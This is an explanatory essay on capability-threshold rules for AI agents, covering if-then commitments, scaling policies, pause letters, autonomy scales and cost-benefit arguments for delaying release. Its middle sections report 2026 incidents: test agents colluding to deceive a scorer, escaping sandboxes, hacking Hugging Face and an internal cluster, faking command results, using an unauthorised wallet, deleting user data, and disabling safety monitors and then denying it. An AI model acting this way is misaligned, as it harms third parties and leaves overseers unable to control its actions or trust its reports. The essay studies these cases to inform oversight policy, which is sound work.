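# Capability thresholds for AI agents: should systems above a set level be withheld until their controls are understood?

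## What a capability-threshold rule is

A capability-threshold rule ties the release or use of an AI system to what the system can do. The rule sets a level of capability in advance, and the developer withholds any system that reaches it until the developer can show that a stated condition holds, usually that certain safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as monitoring, limits on who has access, or training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can release or use systems below the level as before. Several of the largest AI companies have published rules of roughly this form since 2023. Whether to withhold a system is a most pressing question for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

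### From language model to agent

A large language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, engineers surround the model with software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness translates the model's output into actions and the results back into input for the model. The scaffold supplies tools, such as a web browser, and aids, such as a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The system can then repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the outcome.

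An agent repairing a faulty program, for example, might read the code, change a file, run the tests, find that two still fail and try a different change, without a person directing each step. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop.

An AI model can act through tool calling, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software executes it. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) covers this technique. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products, including chat assistants with added tools, agents that operate a web browser and agents for businesses. It uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes. That shorthand is enough for a capability-threshold rule, which concerns what an agent can do and not whether it has intentions.

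Agents of this kind are recent. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, says that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first threshold policy in September 2023. They now browse the web, write and run code, and use computers. A chat model does harm mainly through what a person does with its answers, but an agent can also do harm directly.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Capability thresholds affect these companies first because a new level of capability normally appears first in their systems.

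### The four components

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) describes a capability-threshold rule as an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The "if" part specifies a threshold and a test for whether a system has crossed it. The "then" part specifies what the developer withholds and what condition must be met before release.

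A hypothetical company is building an agent that probes its customers' computer networks for weaknesses so that the customers can fix them. An agent good enough at this job could also break into networks without their owners' permission.

Before it trains the agent, the company writes down its threshold as the ability to take control of a mid-sized firm's network without human help. An agent that can do this is over the threshold even if it never has. The company also has to decide which version of the agent counts, since the same model may fail with one set of tools and succeed with another. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) counted a capability as present if engineers could bring it out with further work, including better tools and prompts, that cost less than 1% of what the model's training cost.

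The company cannot test the agent on real firms, so it builds twenty mock networks, gives the agent a day on each, and decides beforehand that four captures will count as crossing the threshold. It sets the mark low deliberately. Karnofsky describes this kind of buffer, which triggers safeguards when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is plainly present. He also points out that most tests in use are easier than the task people fear. If a model fails an easy version despite the testers' serious efforts to get the best out of it, it very probably lacks the real capability, but testers learn much less from a pass. Suppose the agent captures seven networks.

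What the company holds back at this point depends on what it promised. It could cancel the public launch but let its own engineers keep using the agent (internal deployment), confine the agent to a sealed laboratory, or stop training a stronger successor. Anthropic separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Containment risks include theft, which cancelling a launch does not prevent, and the model escaping during internal use. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposes a strict rule under which a developer that cannot stop users from getting help with bioweapons should not deploy the model even internally. A developer that cannot secure the model against theft should not develop more models with such capabilities until it can.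 The invented company cancels its launch and keeps the agent in a sealed laboratory, where safety staff can study it.

The rule also sets its release condition in advance. Outside specialists get four weeks to try to make the agent attack a network without the owner's consent, with every safeguard switched on, and the agent can be released only if they fail. If they succeed, it stays in the laboratory while engineers improve the safeguards and the specialists try again, so the delay lasts until the safeguards hold.

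Karnofsky suggests adversarial testing of this kind, or red teaming, to check safeguards against misuse. It reveals less about whether an agent might attack a network without being told to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) therefore also required dependable evidence that a model at the highest level of danger would not start the most dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Such evidence is hard to get, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was generally not possible at the time to produce affirmative evidence of a model's safety.

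Without the withholding and the release condition, a capability-threshold rule only calls for closer attention to a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses this looser sense in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes thresholds as points at which a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. A company can therefore have thresholds without having promised to withhold any system.

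Somebody must also decide whether the agent was tested fairly on the twenty networks and whether the specialists tried hard enough. In the invented company that person is the chief executive, who also wants to launch. Under OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. Leadership could also act without the group. All of these people belonged to the company, though OpenAI planned outside audits of its test results. Karnofsky thinks that if-then commitments will in the long run need qualified external auditors and regulation to back them, and that governments should hold developers to stricter terms than developers would choose for themselves.

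### Rules that look similar

A capability-threshold rule stops a developer only if its system has crossed the threshold and its safeguards fall short. This is narrower than a general pause on development, which stops work on every system above some line, for a set period or until further notice, regardless of test results.

A ban on particular uses, such as letting software decide who gets a loan, applies to weak and strong systems alike and leaves both available for all other uses.

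A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, restricts an input. Regulators could apply it before a system exists, but compute is only a rough guide to what the finished system can do. OpenAI gave compute a smaller role in its 2023 framework, which called for repeating its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

A limit on estimated risk considers how likely and how severe harm would be, given an agent's safeguards, users and setting. A very capable agent in a locked laboratory might meet such a limit despite being far above any capability threshold. Real policies mix the two approaches. OpenAI labelled its levels "risk" but defined most of them by what a model could do, then scored each model again with its safeguards in place.

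### How the idea developed

The first demand to draw wide attention was blunter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If the laboratories would not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposal would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable. That is a release condition of a sort, but the letter gave no test for meeting it and based the trigger for the pause on a comparison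 with one existing model.

No such pause took place. The institute marked the end of the six months, on 22 September, with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Anthropic had put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect three days earlier. The idea behind the policy came from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, which became METR. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also credits METR with introducing the idea.

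Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safety measures that a model at that level would need. The company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could put the required measures in place. Its models at the time were at the second level, and it had defined the levels only up to the third. It promised to define each further level before it first trained a model at the level below. Around the time of the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic explained its reasoning by comparing AI to a car industry in which any new car model might develop a dangerous ability, such as accelerating to supersonic speed.

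A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR argued that such policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry, because development continues unless dangerous capabilities appear. METR added an important condition, that the evaluations must be accurate enough. The following month, after readers complained, it amended the text to clarify that it did not see these policies as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one.

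OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The framework rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. A model that scored "high" could therefore be developed further but not released.

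The idea spread beyond its first few adopters in May 2024, when sixteen organisations, from Amazon and Microsoft to China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text is archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertook to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a system at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could decide most of the content of its own rule. It could define its thresholds by capability, by estimates of risk or by other factors, and would take advice from governments "as appropriate". The UK government later added further signatories. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to work on shared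 thresholds of their own.

Karnofsky's paper appeared that September. He did not coin the term "if-then commitments"; Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended them in the journal *Science* the same year, according to the forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. His paper added a general account of how the parts of the rule fit together, whether a company adopts it voluntarily or a regulator enforces it. His later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six capabilities that might serve as thresholds. Karnofsky is not a neutral source. He helped to develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, and discloses a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He does acknowledge the idea's limits, describing the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warning that it might not be ready if dangerous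 capabilities arrived within a few years.

Both the company policies and the calls for a pause have changed over time. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between October 2024 and May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The statement is close to a capability-threshold rule for development because, unlike the 2023 letter, it attached the prohibition to a level of capability and gave conditions for lifting it.

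The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" facing governments and companies. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. A capability-threshold rule is an attempt to decide on the response now and use tests to determine when it applies. Should developers withhold AI agents above a set level until there is good evidence that people can control them, even if the tests are imperfect and some rivals refuse to do the same?

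## The argument for withholding, premise by premise

The argument for withholding a very capable agent until its developer can show that people control it has five premises:

1. Above some level of capability, an agent could cause severe harm.
2. Agents act without a person checking each step, so people find errors late.
3. Nobody has shown that existing safeguards work at that level.
4. Some of the harm would be permanent, whereas a developer can end a delay.
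5. Withholding the agent lowers the risk.

If all five premises are true, a developer should withhold such an agent for as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the losses from delay. The premises don't specify how large either is, so someone can accept all five and still favour release. Events in 2026 bear on most of them, especially a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

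In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of other AI models.

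The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. In each problem, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and return with a "flag", a string that proves it got in. Some of the problems were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

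OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent from the internet and the other agents, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal store. On 8 July an agent with an impossible problem began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any problem. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and some ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments for the others.

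The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made the site's servers disclose unrelated data. About 700 agents joined in. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they were motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked and less by stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most took part because they expected it to help the group's research, while a few declined. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to beat, so none of this could have raised their scores.

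The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained complete control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's internal networks, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI's staff to discover the activity.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing how well the company's safeguards worked, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

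### Severe harm

The agents found several previously unknown software flaws and combined them into a working attack on a real company. This is strong evidence that agents can now seriously damage computer networks. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. It could not tell how much the coordination helped overall. A developer that tests one agent at a time may therefore underestimate what many copies can do together. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

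The damage was moderate, though. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and getting from this break-in to a catastrophe takes further assumptions, which critics of thresholds call speculative. Anthropic has admitted similar incidents, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. If they are right, better test design would remove much of the danger without developers having to withhold their systems.

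The incident's ordinary causes are less reassuring than they seem, because developers and their customers will keep making small mistakes and setting tasks that turn out to be impossible. A weaker agent given the same impossible problem would have failed and stopped, but this one was capable enough to turn the mistake into a break-in at another company.

The weakness of the first premise is that it doesn't include a specific capability level. The July attack is good evidence that some agents are above any sensible threshold for attacking computer networks, at least when they work in large numbers with a lot of computing power. It isn't evidence that they could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, a capability that would need its own threshold and tests.

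### Errors that people find late

The first message between agents that were supposed to work alone was sent on 12 May during a training run. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board. Staff rebuilt the shared store and restarted the tests. Nearly ten weeks passed between the first message and the alert of 19 July.

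OpenAI has since published other cases of misconduct by its agents. The first six reports under its new disclosure framework came out in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and its disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI again did not discover or disclose them until months later.

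In one case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after questioning several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

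Agents have also caused trouble outside tests. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's own reports on its models. METR believes most of the 24 occurred in real use.

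Late discovery may still be avoidable, because software can check every step even if people cannot. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, and it says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on those tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever it trains or tests an equally or more capable model with tools. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

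In October, however, OpenAI reported that two agents had interfered with the monitoring itself (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that was repairing a testing system switched off alerts to the security team. It had been told earlier not to send messages during a search of the workplace chat app, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

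Both agents were doing internal coding work, and OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence but admits it has no "satisfying explanation", ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. Even if the behaviour was benign, a monitor that an agent can turn off by misreading an instruction is a poor answer to the second premise. However, OpenAI published both cases within three weeks, much faster than the months it took to publish most of the earlier ones.

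### Safeguards that nobody has shown to work

OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, so it ran the July tests without most of its safeguards, including the instructions, reviewing software and filters that surround its public products. It later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the public ChatGPT setup can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and says the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The break-in therefore does not show that the safeguards on released products fail. The same caution applies to published misconduct cases that occurred in training or testing.

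It does show that one safeguard failed while it was on. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the agents worked, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. They also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, METR found that an agent had faked a command's result by secretly running a different command. These were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

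OpenAI's figure of a hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but the company measured it itself, after the event and on one set of tasks. The remaining risk also depends on how often the agents would attack without safeguards. If that were, hypothetically, one run in 50, the reduction would make it one in 5,000, and a company running 100,000 such tasks should still expect about 20 attacks on infrastructure. The monitors are limited too, because they depend on models writing down their reasoning, and newer models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so.

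The third premise puts the burden of proof on the developer. Critics could object that no developer can prove that something will never happen, but a release condition can require less than proof. The invented company's condition was that outside specialists attack the safeguards and fail to defeat them. The public record on the July models contains nothing of that kind.

That record also depends heavily on what developers decide to publish. Researchers documented that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, from mid-May and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI had known for weeks. It said it didn't disclose the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. No American law required disclosure, as Fortune (2026) explains, though the European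 Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The 19 published cases show that certain kinds of misconduct happen, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which to publish and the total number of runs is unknown.

### Harm that lasts

Some of what the agents did is hard to reverse, whereas a developer can end a delay whenever it chooses. During the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset would not remove any copies that strangers may have made. A user without a backup cannot recover a deleted database. If thieves steal a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, the developer cannot recall them.

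But delay can also cause permanent harm. If a hospital has to wait three months for an agent that could help it find and repair flaws in its software, criminals may use those flaws in the meantime. A patient may die waiting for a treatment that depends on research agents would have sped up. Much of the harm that agents do can also be repaired, as when OpenAI cancelled exposed credentials and rebuilt its software store. The fourth premise therefore holds only for harm that can't be repaired, and only if the delay causes no permanent harm itself. It is strongest where the possible harm is much larger than any benefit from a few months' use of the agent.

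### Whether withholding lowers the risk

A delay reduces risk if the developer uses it to make the agent safer or if other people use it to prepare. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to safety and security work and built stronger barriers between its agents and the internet. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it collected more evidence on how its models behave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that the company may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

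The July attack is nevertheless an awkward example for supporters of withholding, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A rule that only stopped public releases would therefore have prevented almost none of the attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, which is the kind of test that a capability-threshold rule requires. Withholding can lower this kind of risk only if it also covers internal use, and the tests themselves need strong safeguards.

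Developers also learn from releasing an agent. Millions of users try it on tasks that no tester would think of, and this may be the only way to find some faults. A developer can get part of this benefit from a small release to selected customers, with less at stake if something goes wrong.

A developer that waits also cannot make its rivals wait. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to match the abilities of the July agents soon. If they do, one company's delay removes only the risk that its own agent adds.

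### Putting numbers on a delay

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that releasing an agent today carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, in millions of dollars or any other common measure. The expected loss is 10 units. If the developer instead waited three months and worked on safeguards, the chance would fall to 0.4% and the expected loss to 4 units, a gain of 6 units. But users and the company would lose 1.5 units a month in benefits and income, or 4.5 in all, so waiting would be better by 1.5 units.

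If the same work cuts the chance only to 0.7%, the gain is 3 units. The delay still loses 4.5 units, so immediate release is better by 1.5. The two options are equal if the wait brings the chance down to 0.55%. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster that finely, so two careful people may accept all five premises and still disagree about what to do. The result also depends on the size of the disaster, since even a cut to 0.7% justifies the wait if the disaster would do more than 1,500 units of harm.

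The same calculation helps determine how long to wait. Suppose the first month's work cuts the chance by 0.3 percentage points, the second month's by 0.2 and the third month's by 0.1. The gains are 3, 2 and 1 units, and each month of delay loses 1.5 units, so waiting two months is better than waiting three. The developer learns how quickly the work is going only while doing it, which is a reason to tie release to a condition rather than a fixed date.

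So far the numbers leave out the value of learning something during the wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this value in a 1974 paper on whether to develop a natural area. If development is permanent and better information is on its way, developing now destroys the chance to act on that information. They called the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, and showed that it can be a reason to wait even for someone who has no special dislike of risk.

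Another set of invented numbers illustrates their point. An agent would bring benefits worth 20 units, but there is a 10% chance of a fault that would do 150 units of permanent harm. Immediate release is worth 20 minus 15, or 5 units, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting loses 4.5 units, as before, but the developer learns during the wait whether the fault exists and releases the agent only if there is none. Waiting is therefore worth 90% of 20, minus 4.5, or 13.5 units.

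The advantage of waiting depends on how good the tests are. If they reveal nothing, the developer releases the agent after the delay and ends up with only 0.5 units. In this example, waiting is better than immediate release if the tests would catch the fault at least 35% of the time. The advantage also depends on the harm being permanent. If the developer could release the agent, notice the fault and withdraw it before it did much damage, there would be far less reason to wait.

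### The precautionary principle

People who would rather not rely on probabilities that nobody can measure can appeal to the precautionary principle instead. Under its weaker form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this form. The stronger form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. "No release until proven safe" applies the stronger form to agents.

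Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, including forbidding something, so a principle that rules out every serious risk rules out every option. In his view, people think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, a ban on a capable agent may feel cautious to someone who pictures the agent attacking a hospital's network but overlooks the flaws it could have found there before an attacker did.

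Sunstein's objection is a good one against withholding every agent that might be dangerous. It has less force against a capability-threshold rule, which applies only above a set level and ends when the developer meets the release condition. Sunstein supported a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which society should take special care over the worst outcomes when it cannot estimate their probability, while still weighing the downsides of that care. A well-designed threshold rule could fit this principle. But if no developer could ever meet the release condition, the rule would amount to a permanent ban, and Sunstein's objection would apply in full.

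### How much to ask for

Public calls for caution differ greatly in how much of the argument they rely on. One of the most demanding is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

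The prohibition covers development as well as release, so its supporters must believe that merely building such a system is too dangerous. The requirement of public support also goes beyond the five premises. Even if every expert agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, the prohibition would stay in place until the public wanted one. Defending that requirement takes a further premise about democracy, that people should have a say in whether anyone builds something that could change their lives so much.

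Employees of several leading AI companies ask for much less in their letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They want the American government to back international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories include senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names on 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

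Someone could sign this letter while believing that today's safeguards are good enough, as long as they think a slowdown might one day become necessary and the tools for it would take time to build. This resembles Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, since preparing now sacrifices little and keeps a valuable option open. A capability-threshold rule is more restrictive than the letter's proposal, because it can hold back a finished system that a company wants to sell today. But it is less restrictive than the Statement on Superintelligence, because the developer can go ahead as soon as it meets the release condition, whether or not the public approves.

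## How autonomy differs from capability

People call an AI system "agentic" either because it can finish a long task alone, which is capability, or because someone has allowed it to, which is autonomy. A bank could have an agent that is able to run its payments unaided and still require a clerk to confirm every transfer. That agent would have high capability and low autonomy, and it would be unclear whether a rule against "highly agentic" systems covered it.

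Autonomy can rise while capability stays the same. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often.

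### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests actions | Plan the work and make the decisions |
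| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

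The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the user chooses what to read and the agent summarises it, while at level 5 the agent finds the literature, analyses the data and delivers a finished report.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and traces the general idea to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that some other scales grade the agent's performance or the agent's own role. A rule that mentions "level 4" therefore has to name the scale.

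An agent's level of autonomy depends on its design, so a test of skill cannot measure it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks, first without help and then with gradually more, and recording the least help it needs to pass. But an agent that stops because its developers told it to ask would get the same level as one that stops because it is stuck.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate.

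### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build the most autonomous agents. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

Their scale also has five levels, but it grades how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At the second, the model picks between paths. At the third, it chooses a tool and its settings, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

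They then examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, change as autonomy rises. They concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow, while for efficiency both benefits and risks can grow. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that nobody foresaw, and may override the limits that people set. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate systems.

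Mitchell and colleagues' definition is hard to turn into a rule. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the scale, but many stay within constraints because they work in a sandbox or wait for approval. Feng and colleagues would give the same agent a low level of autonomy if it had to consult its user before each action. Mitchell and colleagues also hold that people should always keep some control, so no amount of evidence would lift their proposed ban.

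Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could counteract human error, and Feng and colleagues accept that users may make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. Two of the paper's own contributors have since raised a more damaging objection, that human control is often weak in practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. An agent produces plans and explanations faster than a person can read them, so the user starts approving requests without looking closely. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved more often.

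They still want people in charge, and recommend remedies such as breaks, rotating staff and planting known errors to see whether the supervisor notices. If they are right, a semi-autonomous agent is safer than a fully autonomous one only when its supervisor has the time and skill to refuse.

### The case for AI that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing agency from the model itself. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a dangerous loss of control requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. They worry most about goals, because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown and gain power, and nobody knows how to specify goals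 precisely enough to rule this out.

"Scientist AI", a proposed alternative to AI agents, would answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

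A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to make such a predictor dangerous. In the design it describes, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. To use invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors up to a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that C and R are small. The result does not cover people who misuse the predictor or agents that others build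 on top of it.

That omission matters for a release rule because, as the 2025 paper concedes, a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and counts any question-answering system that interacts with a persistent environment as an agent, though a more limited one, whose actions are text. It also predicts that economic pressure will push developers towards full autonomy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this pressure but hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system offers many of the same benefits.

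The guardrail has its own critics. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but the critics respond that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One possible reason is that customers want a system that does the work, in addition to one that predicts the results.

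### Release criteria and kinds of capability

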